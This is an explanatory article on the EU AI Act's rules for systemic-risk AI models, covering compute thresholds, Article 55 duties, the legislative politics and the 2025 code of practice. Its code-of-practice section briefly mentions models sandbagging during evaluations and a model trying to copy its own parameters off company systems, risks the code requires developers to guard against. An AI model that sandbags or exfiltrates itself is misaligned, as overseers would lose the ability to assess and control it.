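# The EU AI Act's rules for systemic-risk AI models in European politics since 2024

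## What the systemic-risk rules require and how EU law is changed

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it covers AI systems, meaning finished products and how people use them. Chapter V covers the models underlying those products, and a few of its articles place extra duties on companies that develop the most capable models. These systemic-risk rules consist of the four duties in Article 55 and the provisions on classification and notification that trigger them. Since 2025 the EU has pursued a programme of "simplification" to reduce the regulatory burden on companies. In July 2026, as part of that programme, it postponed the Act's rules for sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, but left the systemic-risk rules almost unchanged.

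### Which models the rules cover

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. The definition in Article 3 of the Act contains no number, which makes it hard for a firm to tell whether the law applies to it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a rule of thumb. A model counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is one step of computer arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Training a model with a billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on a large body of data typically takes about 10^23 of these operations. The rule has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model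 that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition however much computing its training took.

The Commission, the EU's executive, bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but they do not bind developers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and could cause large-scale harm across the EU. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the full legal definition. The risk must come from a model's "high-impact capabilities". It must significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products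 that depend on the model. The European Commission gives loss of control over a model as an example.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. In late 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* put the number of companies developing systemic-risk models at "a handful".

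### The 10^25 threshold

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model counts as a systemic-risk model if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure and easy to dispute, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb threshold for general-purpose models.

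Developers usually estimate the total with a short formula, which the Commission's guidelines accept for some large language models:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 is there because each token costs about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

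6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is 3.6 times the threshold. The European Commission allows an error of 30% in such estimates, but even a figure 30% lower would be about 2.5 × 10^25, still above the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text would come to 6.3 × 10^24, which is below it.

The formula suits "dense" models, in which every parameter is used to process every token. For other designs, a developer can calculate the compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. Under the guidelines' assumptions, training on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would cross the threshold in just over three weeks.

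The total depends partly on choices about what to count. The European Commission counts the main training run, later fine-tuning and the computing used to generate private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away. It leaves out safety testing and failed experiments. It also leaves out the training of a larger "parent" model when the developer trains a smaller model to imitate it, a process called distillation. Because of this exclusion, a distilled model could perform nearly as well as the most advanced models and still stay under 10^25.

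In such cases, the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. According to the Commission, the criteria include tests of the model's capabilities, its number of users and its access to tools.

### Notifying the Commission, and contesting the label

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate before a run begins whether the model will cross the threshold. Notification can therefore be due before the model is usable. If a developer doesn't give notice, the Commission can designate the model anyway and may fine the company.

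When it notifies the Commission, a developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case. The most natural argument is that the model, though trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, is well behind the best models, supported by benchmark results. The Commission does not accept good safeguards as grounds for exemption, because in its view a model with strong safeguards still poses the risk they are there to manage. It counts safeguards towards compliance instead.

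If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. When the Commission has designated a model for equivalent capabilities or impact, the developer can request a reassessment after six months, but only on new grounds. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets.

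The rules apply to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, including the American companies that dominate the field. The rules mostly don't apply to businesses that adapt someone else's model, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats them as developers in their own right only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

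### The duties of all general-purpose models

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists a lighter set of duties for all developers of general-purpose models, whether their models are above or below the threshold. Developers must keep technical documentation on the model, including how they trained and tested it, and hand it over on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

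Open-source developers that release a model under a free licence and publish its parameters need not prepare the two sets of documentation or appoint a representative, unless the model carries systemic risk. They must still meet the copyright and training-summary duties.

### The four duties of Article 55

The systemic-risk duties come on top of these. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, from an AI-safety advocacy group that maintains an online copy of the Act, reproduces all four:

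- Developers must evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and the developer must document the work.
- They must assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level, along with the sources of those risks, whether these lie in the model's development, its release or its use.
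- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", with possible corrective measures. Serious incidents include a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.
- They must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure that holds it. Theft of the model is one of the dangers the European Commission has in mind.

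Article 55 does not name specific dangerous capabilities or set a level of acceptable risk. Developers must notify, assess and report, but they do not need the Commission's approval to release a model. Until a European technical standard exists, they can show compliance by following the code of practice, a voluntary document of July 2025 that turns the four duties into specific measures. A company that prefers its own methods must persuade the Commission that they are adequate. How strict Article 55 is in practice therefore depends heavily on texts that rank below the law.

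It is also somewhat unclear when the duties begin. The European Commission holds that a model's life starts with its main training run and that developers must manage systemic risk continuously from then on. But Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The two are hard to reconcile for a model that a company trains and uses internally but has not released. The Commission's reading is sensible for safety, but it is not final.

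### How high-risk systems differ

Despite the similar names, a high-risk system is different from a systemic-risk model. It is an AI system used in a sensitive area, such as hiring, policing or medical devices. Its use, rather than its capability, makes it high-risk, so even a simple program that ranks job applicants can qualify.

The high-risk rules therefore reach many more firms, including makers of recruitment software and medical equipment that have never trained a large model. These firms' duties resemble those in product-safety law. The amended articles in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the July 2026 law, require, among other things, training data that meets quality criteria, technical documentation, a quality management system, and a conformity assessment, which is a formal procedure for showing that the system meets the requirements. Some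 organisations that use such a system must also assess its effect on fundamental rights. National authorities do most of the supervision of high-risk systems, whereas the Commission alone enforces the model rules.

A single product can involve both the systemic-risk and the high-risk rules. If a software company builds a tool for screening job applicants on a systemic-risk model, the model's developer is responsible for the Article 55 duties and the software company for the high-risk duties.

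Firms with high-risk systems also depend much more on harmonised standards, the detailed technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A firm that follows the relevant standard is legally presumed to comply. Without a standard, it has to work out for itself what, for example, adequate data quality means for its product. The July 2026 law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), lists the delay in preparing these standards as one reason for higher-than-expected compliance costs. Article 55 also refers to standards, but frontier developers could rely on the code of practice until standards were ready.

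### The original timetable

The 2024 text phased in the Act's obligations over three years. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, a law firm's copy of the original provision, lists most of the dates. The deadline for older models is in Article 111.

| Date | What the 2024 text provided |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply, including the systemic-risk rules |
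| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over model developers begin, including fines; most high-risk rules apply |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply; rules for high-risk systems in regulated products apply |

In the amended version of Article 113 on ai-act-law.eu (*Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*), the rules for high-risk systems apply later, but the chapter on AI models still applies from the same date.

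From August 2025 to August 2026, frontier developers had binding duties that the European Commission could not yet enforce. The Commission could already decide which models fell into the systemic-risk category, and it insisted that the duties applied even without penalties.

The 2027 deadline applies to models from before August 2025. An improved version of such a model can keep that deadline only if it is built on the same main training run, because the Commission treats everything a developer builds on one such run as the same model.

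### How the EU makes and amends its laws

Changing the Act's articles requires another EU law, which, with few exceptions, only the Commission can propose. The European Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect every five years, and the Council, where ministers from the 27 national governments sit, must both agree to the proposal. In the Parliament, one or more members called rapporteurs lead the committees' work on amendments, and the full chamber votes. The Council normally decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Negotiators from the Parliament and the Council then meet with the Commission in closed talks, known as trilogues, and bring back a common text for both bodies to adopt.

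The AI Act took this route, starting with the Commission's proposal in April 2021. According to European Sources Online, a database on EU affairs, the Council settled its position on 6 December 2022 and the Parliament on 14 June 2023. Their negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. The Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May 2024.

An omnibus law amends several existing acts at once. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, changed the AI Act together with EU regulations on aviation safety and machinery. It followed the ordinary legislative procedure and became law in about eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act, and this speed is part of the appeal of an omnibus. The risk for anyone who wants to keep the existing rules is that the Parliament and the Council can add changes the Commission never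 proposed, so a bill to delay one chapter can lead to bargaining over another. The Commission can change some technical details, including the 10^25 threshold, without the full procedure by adopting a delegated act, which the Parliament or the Council can block.

Members of the Parliament sit in party groups based on political affiliation, not country. When the chamber first met after the 2024 elections, it had 720 members. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) was the largest group with 188, followed by the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D) with 136. The liberal Renew group had 77, Greens/EFA (an alliance of greens and regionalists) had 53, and The Left had 46. The groups to the right of the EPP were the national-conservative European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) with 78 and two far-right groups, Patriots for Europe with 84 and Europe of Sovereign Nations with 25.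 Another 33 members belonged to no group.

With these numbers, the EPP could choose its partners. A majority of the whole house is 361 votes, and the EPP could assemble 401 with S&D and Renew or 375 with the three groups to its right. The groups to its left could not reach a majority without it. National delegations sometimes vote differently from their group, so these totals are only a rough guide to any particular vote.

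## From the 2023 compromise to the calls for a pause in summer 2025

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use. A model that can draft contracts, write software and answer medical questions has no single use, so it fits none of the categories. According to Mondaq's *EU AI regulation*, a legal briefing, this is why the final Act treats models separately. The law firm White & Case traces the model rules to the position that Parliament took in June 2023, about half a year after the release of ChatGPT. The Council had started earlier, and Clifford Chance's *The EU's AI Act* (2023) credits both institutions, with Parliament going further.

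Negotiators mostly spoke of "foundation models", a term that the Act later replaced with "general-purpose AI models". Business leaders objected early. In *Open Letter EU AI Act*, they urged European decision-makers to revise the draft, especially for generative AI, and to agree on something more "proportionate". One of them, Daniel Abbou, then head of the German AI Association, signed a similar appeal two years later.

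### The Franco-German-Italian paper

Spain held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023 and so negotiated with Parliament on behalf of the national governments. Its negotiators had made progress on a graduated system, with stricter duties for more powerful models, until Germany, France and Italy turned against it in November. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes the reversal to pressure from AI companies in those countries.

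The three governments set out their alternative in a "non-paper", an informal position document, which Reuters reported on 18 November and Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) covered a day later. They wanted developers of foundation models to follow codes of conduct instead of statutory duties, an approach they called "mandatory self-regulation". According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, any company, large or small, could choose whether to sign. The commitments would be binding on companies that signed, but there would at first be no sanctions for breaking them.

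The governments argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI because the risks lie in how people apply the technology and not in the technology itself, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. They also did not want to put "untested norms" into law, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported, and they offered self-regulation for an interim period.

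That claim is fairly convincing for a hiring tool, where much depends on the employer's data and how the employer uses the scores. It is much less convincing for the theft of a model or loss of control over one, because those dangers can exist before any other company has built a product. A law that covered only applications would also make companies that build on someone else's model responsible for defects they can't fix, since they usually can't retrain the model.

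Two start-ups that trained their own foundation models, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, lobbied hard for this position. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued publicly that the Act should remain a product-safety law. He compared a foundation model to a programming language, which governments don't regulate even though they ban malware written in it. He thought rules for finished products would affect the models indirectly, because product makers would favour models that helped them comply. Aleph Alpha also wanted the law to regulate uses of the technology rather than the technology itself. Both companies stood to gain, since duties on applications would fall mostly on their customers.

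Critics objected that the industry would be writing its own rules with nobody to check them. On 28 November, a group of AI experts warned the German government in a letter that an Act that did not cover foundation models would be considered a historic failure.

### The compromise of December 2023

By then the dispute had put the whole Act in doubt. Data Protection Report's *The EU's AI Act* (2023) describes uncertainty over whether negotiators could finish before Spain's presidency ended in December, or even before the European elections in June 2024. The Commission proposed a text that kept the tiers but, in Taylor Wessing's judgement, weakened regulation overall.

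The final round opened on 6 December, and the negotiators dealt with models first. They needed more than 22 hours to agree, according to *EU reaches deal on world's first comprehensive AI regulation* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Developers of all general-purpose models would have transparency duties, and those whose models could cause systemic risk would have further duties, which became Article 55. The threshold of 10^25 operations was already part of the deal. The Council's summary, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Council of the EU summary of AI Act agreement* (2023) reproduces, also mentions provisions for general-purpose AI that a company builds into a high-risk system, so the rules for models and for high-risk systems were separate but linked from the start.

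Parliament had won binding duties for model developers, with the heavy ones reserved for a small top tier. The three governments lost on self-regulation, but the code of practice resembles the codes of conduct they had proposed in their paper. One large difference is that a developer who refuses to sign the code must still obey the law. The high threshold also helped smaller developers, and probably kept Mistral and Aleph Alpha outside Article 55 at the time, which was much of what their governments had wanted.

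### The Draghi report and the competitiveness programme

The June 2024 elections strengthened the parties to the right of the EPP. But the argument that Europe had regulated itself into decline also came from the political centre. In September 2023, before the Act's final negotiations, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had asked Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, for a study of competitiveness. He delivered it a year later.

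In the main volume, *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), Draghi complains that many EU laws "take a precautionary approach". His example is the AI Act's rules for systemic-risk models, not its rules for high-risk systems. The Act, he writes, "imposes additional regulatory requirements on general purpose AI models" once they "exceed a pre-defined threshold of computational power", which is "a threshold which some state-of-the-art models already exceed".

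The example fits Draghi's argument poorly, because a duty that starts at 10^25 operations already falls mainly on large companies. Draghi counts about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and he concludes that only larger companies, often from outside the EU, can afford to comply. He wants to exempt small and medium-sized firms from rules that only large companies can meet. But a start-up that can't pay for the training run won't face this duty, and by the estimates Draghi cites, training a next-generation model could soon cost $1 billion, and $10 billion by the end of the decade.

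Other parts of the report apply more clearly to ordinary businesses. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) highlights Draghi's warning about "excessive regulatory and administrative burden" and his concern over unclear overlaps between the AI Act and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Draghi also worried about dependence on foreign technology. According to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, he found that 73% of the foundation models developed since 2017 came from the United States and 15% from China, and that only 11% of EU companies used AI. Those figures are a stronger argument for faster adoption and more European investment than for lighter duties on the developers of the most advanced models, most of whom are American.

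Draghi later turned to the Act's high-risk stage, and in September 2025 he called for a pause on it (Euronews, 2025).

The Commission adopted much of Draghi's programme. In January 2025 it presented its "competitiveness compass", a roadmap for economic growth that builds on his analysis, according to the European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness* page. Von der Leyen also included many of his recommendations in the mission letters that told her commissioners what she expected of them. The Commission promised to cut red tape by 25% for all companies and by more for small ones. The compass did not itself change the AI Act, but this promise gave officials a reason to look for rules to cut.

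### The Paris summit and the liability directive

On 10 and 11 February 2025 France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, used his first speech abroad to attack European regulation. He said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, CBS News reported. More than 60 countries signed a joint statement, but the United States did not, according to the Associated Press (2025).

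Vance's attack was broad, and he singled out laws other than the AI Act. According to IAPP's *Deregulation, competition take center stage at AI Action Summit*, he said that the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, led to censorship and that the GDPR's compliance costs were driving smaller companies out of Europe. The reports of the speech contain no specific demand about the model rules or the high-risk rules.

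On the second day of the summit, the Commission adopted a work programme that included plans to withdraw the AI liability directive. It had proposed this law in 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation in court. Its official reason was that it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reported.

How much Vance contributed to the withdrawal is uncertain. Datta and Hartmann (2025), in *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*, reported that the Commission added the directive to its list of proposals to withdraw after criticism at the summit. *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), published on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, allows that American opposition may have played a part but finds that the proposal was already in trouble. The second account is more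 persuasive, because a proposal with solid support among governments would have been hard to drop so quickly. The withdrawal left Article 55 intact, but it showed that the Commission was willing to give up an AI law, at least one that had not yet passed.

### American objections to the draft code

The American government's more specific complaint concerned the code of practice, which independent experts were drafting to spell out the duties of model developers. The companies had complained first. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the draft "unworkable and infeasible" and said that Meta would not sign it in that form. He said Meta would make sure the Trump administration understood what the company was experiencing in Europe. An executive at Alphabet, Google's parent company, objected to the draft's provisions on copyright and on model testing by third parties.

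In March, by contrast, lawmakers who had helped shape the Act warned that the Commission might weaken the model rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration, according to Fortune (2025). Their worry was reasonable, since Article 55 is so general that a weak code of practice could make it ineffective without any amendment to the law.

In April, the administration put its position in a letter from the US Mission to the EU to the Commission and several European governments. Bloomberg's *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli) reported that the letter called the code excessively burdensome and offered EU officials access to American technical experts. Accounts of the demand differ. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* described it as a call to withdraw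 the code, whereas *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reported that the administration opposed adopting the code in its current form. Bloomberg's account agrees with the latter.

The Americans were thus mainly targeting the model rules, through the code. A person familiar with the letter told Bloomberg that it also raised concerns about "the AI Act at large", which would include the high-risk rules, but there are no reports that the administration singled those out. The Commission confirmed that it had received the letter and continued its work, but it missed its own deadline of 2 May for the final code. An official attributed the delay to requests for a longer consultation, according to Euronews (2025). The delay soon became the main argument for a pause.

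### Who asked for a pause, and in which rules

The idea of pausing the Act came up in the Council on 6 June 2025. According to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*, Poland, which then held the presidency, promoted a pause for "certain parts" of the Act, and Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, did not rule out a delay. Poland's wording could have covered the rules for AI models, those for high-risk systems, or both.

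Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, went further on 23 June, when he told a committee of the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, that the Act was an example of confusing EU regulation because it was to take effect without common standards. He said that Europe risked falling further behind and that companies might not offer new products there. In the official record, the Riksdag's *Europeiska rådet* (2025), he names neither the model rules nor the high-risk rules, and he doesn't ask for a pause in that passage. Two days later, his office confirmed to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025) that he would raise a pause at that week's summit of EU leaders.

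VinciWorks' *Growing pressure to delay EU AI Act as member states speak out* calls Kristersson the first EU head of government to support a pause, though Polish and Czech officials had already been open to delay. In July he wrote to von der Leyen to ask for a "grace period" for the Act, according to MLex's *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025). As summarised by MLex, the letter again did not specify which rules he meant. His reasoning suggests the high-risk rules, since mainly the makers of high-risk systems depended on the missing standards, while model developers were waiting for the code.

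Industry groups were more interested in the code. On 26 June, CCIA Europe, which lobbies for technology companies, asked for a pause because "critical parts of the AI Act" were still missing just weeks before rules took effect, according to a Reuters story carried by KFGO. CCIA wanted the whole Act paused, but the deadline and its complaint both concerned the rules for general-purpose models.

A letter from European start-ups and investors followed on 30 June. Johannes Schildt, a Swedish health-technology founder, told Sifted that Kristersson had inspired him to write it, and he gathered close to 30 supporters within days (*Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout*, 2025). They wanted to pause the rollout of the whole Act, citing delays in the code for general-purpose models, according to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025). Some of their worries had little to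 do with those models. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, which makes AI-generated video, feared that each member state would interpret and enforce the rules differently. That is a fair concern about high-risk systems, which national authorities supervise, but the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

The most prominent appeal came on 3 July, when more than 40 chief executives asked for a two-year "clock-stop", as Euronews reported in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (2025). The EU AI Champions Initiative, which organised the appeal, had launched at the Paris summit, led by the investment firm General Catalyst. The executives wanted the pause to cover the rules for "high-risk AI systems", due in August 2026, and those for "general-purpose AI models", due in August 2025. They also asked for both sets of rules to be simplified during the pause.

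Most of the signatories ran companies that use AI or build products with it, among them Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, Carrefour and BNP Paribas. The high-risk rules were probably the larger burden for these companies, and clear duties on model developers could even help them by giving them better information about the models they buy. A few signatories ran companies that train models, including Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Robin Rombach of the image-generation company Black Forest Labs. Abbou also signed, now on behalf of the European AI Forum. Mensch had opposed the rules in 2023 too, but then he had tried to keep them out of the law, and now he was asking for a delay.

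Civil-society groups answered that a pause would damage the Act before it had been tried. In the 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), they asked the Commission to implement and enforce the whole law, arguing that even "targeted changes" could weaken fundamental rights and legal certainty. They also complained that industry had too much influence over both the code and the technical standards.

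### The Commission's refusal

The Commission rejected the chief executives' request within a day. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 4 July that there would be no pause or grace period, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. He said the deadlines were set in law.

This firmness also had a practical basis. When the executives published their letter, the model duties were due to apply in 30 days and most of the high-risk rules in 13 months. Moving either date required a new EU law. The institutions would have had to pass one within a month, in the middle of summer, to delay the model duties, but they still had plenty of time to delay the high-risk rules.

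The refusal also did not rule out every delay. Regnier indicated that the Commission was considering delaying the code's application until the end of 2025. Virkkunen had said that she would decide by the end of August whether to pause implementation if standards and guidelines were not ready, according to RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act*. Agence Europe's *European Commission not opening door to generalised "grace period"* reported only that the Commission was not open to a general postponement "at this stage", which left room for a partial one later.

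The Commission published the finished code in July, about three weeks before the deadline (King & Spalding, 2025), which removed the strongest practical argument for delaying the model rules. The duties for general-purpose models, including those in Article 55, took effect on schedule on 2 August 2025, although the Commission could not impose fines for breaches until a year later.

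## The code of practice for the most advanced models, 2024 to 2025

Article 55 is only a few lines long and doesn't say which dangers a developer must test for or which results should stop a release. It requires adequate cybersecurity without specifying which attackers the developer must keep out. Developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", which could mean a day or a month. The legislators left these details to a code of practice, which experts can revise without a new law.

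### Who wrote the code

The AI Office began the process in July 2024 and appointed 13 independent experts to write the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the office chose them partly because they had no financial interests at stake. Nine of them wrote the part for systemic-risk models, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The chairs among them were Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna; Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning; and Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament.

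Companies, academics, copyright holders, civil-society groups and national governments commented on the code. The European Commission counts more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

*EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a guide by the law firm Freshfields, lists three drafts of the code, from November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the final version of 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) attached numerical indicators to many measures, such as the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level. The experts dropped these indicators in the third draft. The number of safety and security commitments fell from 16 in that draft to ten in the final version.

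### From the written framework to the release decision

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the final text. Companies that sign the chapter first write a Safety and Security Framework, a general plan for managing systemic risk across their models. It sets out when they will test models during development, which levels of risk they distinguish and what safeguards each level would require. They also estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest risk level any of them has reached so far. They must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy.

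For each model, the company then lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and works out which of them are systemic. It must always assess four risks, whatever else it finds:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model could make it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or make the attack more damaging.
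- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

For each systemic risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate". A weak test can make a dangerous model look safe, so testers must work at least as hard to bring out the model's abilities as a plausible attacker would. They must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse than it could because it is being tested. The chapter treats 20 business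 days as enough time for most evaluations.

The company decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the results with risk tiers it defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities. For biological weapons, a company might set one tier for models that save a trained biologist some time and a higher tier for models that could guide a novice through the whole process. The company must add a safety margin because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. If the risk is not acceptable, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

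On paper this is the most demanding part of the chapter, but companies choose their own tiers and judge their own results. The AI Office can question their reasoning, but there is no common limit. Two companies with similar models could therefore reach opposite decisions and both comply, if each could justify its tiers.

### Safeguards, security and outside evaluators

Companies can choose their safeguards, provided these withstand attempts to bypass them. The chapter's examples include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, monitoring what users ask, and giving access to a few vetted users first.

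The security rules are more specific. At a minimum, a company must protect its model from a group equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. It must also guard against insiders, including spies, disgruntled employees and the model itself, if it tries to copy its parameters to another computer. The definition of outside attackers covers only non-state groups, but companies must also consider any other attackers they expect. These rules don't apply to a model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little.

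Before release, both the company's own staff and qualified outside evaluators must test the model. One of the two exceptions applies if the company searches early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The other applies if the model is at least as safe as an existing "safe reference model". The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. This means companies don't have to commission outside tests for every small variant. However, any model released before the code's publication can serve as the reference if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. Some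 reference models may therefore never have gone through the code's assessment.

After release, the company must give outside evaluators free access for further research, normally including a version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its published disclosure rules, and it usually cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

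### Incident reports and the model report

The chapter replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines, which start when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
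| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days after that.

The AI Office learns most about a model from the Safety and Security Model Report, which the company must provide by the time of release. In the report, the company justifies its decision to proceed and describes the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report includes test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can check the company's interpretation of the scores. It also outlines the company's plans for developing the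 model over the next six months. The company must normally update the reports on its most capable models every six months.

If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can let the company submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but the company must send an interim version without delay. The company publishes only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

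Companies must also decide who on their staff is responsible for systemic risk. The suggested arrangement separates the executive who monitors risk from those who run research and products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) offers a detailed checklist for assigning these responsibilities, which suggests that companies needed help with it.

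### Models used only inside the company

A developer can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, for example to write code or help train the next model. The chapter covers some of this internal use. Signatories promise to continue with the "development" or "use" of a model only if its risks are acceptable, and "use" includes use by the company itself, according to the glossary in the Future of Life Institute's copy. They must also run lighter tests at set points during development and protect parameters they have not released.

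The heavier duties depend on whether a company releases its model. The company must complete at least one full risk assessment before placing a model on the market, and its model report is due only then, so it never has to send one for a model it doesn't release. The AI Office may still learn something about an unreleased model indirectly, because the report on a released model must describe any use of that model to develop or test others.

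The experts were more explicit in the second draft. They acknowledged that companies might train some models solely for internal use, and allowed companies not to notify the AI Office if they had strong reason to believe they would not release the model in the EU. The final chapter does not settle how far the Act applies before a model's release, given the Act's exemption for research and testing. This became a practical dispute in late 2026.

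### What changed between drafts

The list of mandatory risks caused the sharpest argument. The European Commission's second draft had five, including large-scale illegal discrimination, which the experts removed in the third draft. CDT, a digital-rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act itself mentions discrimination and privacy among the dangers of these models.

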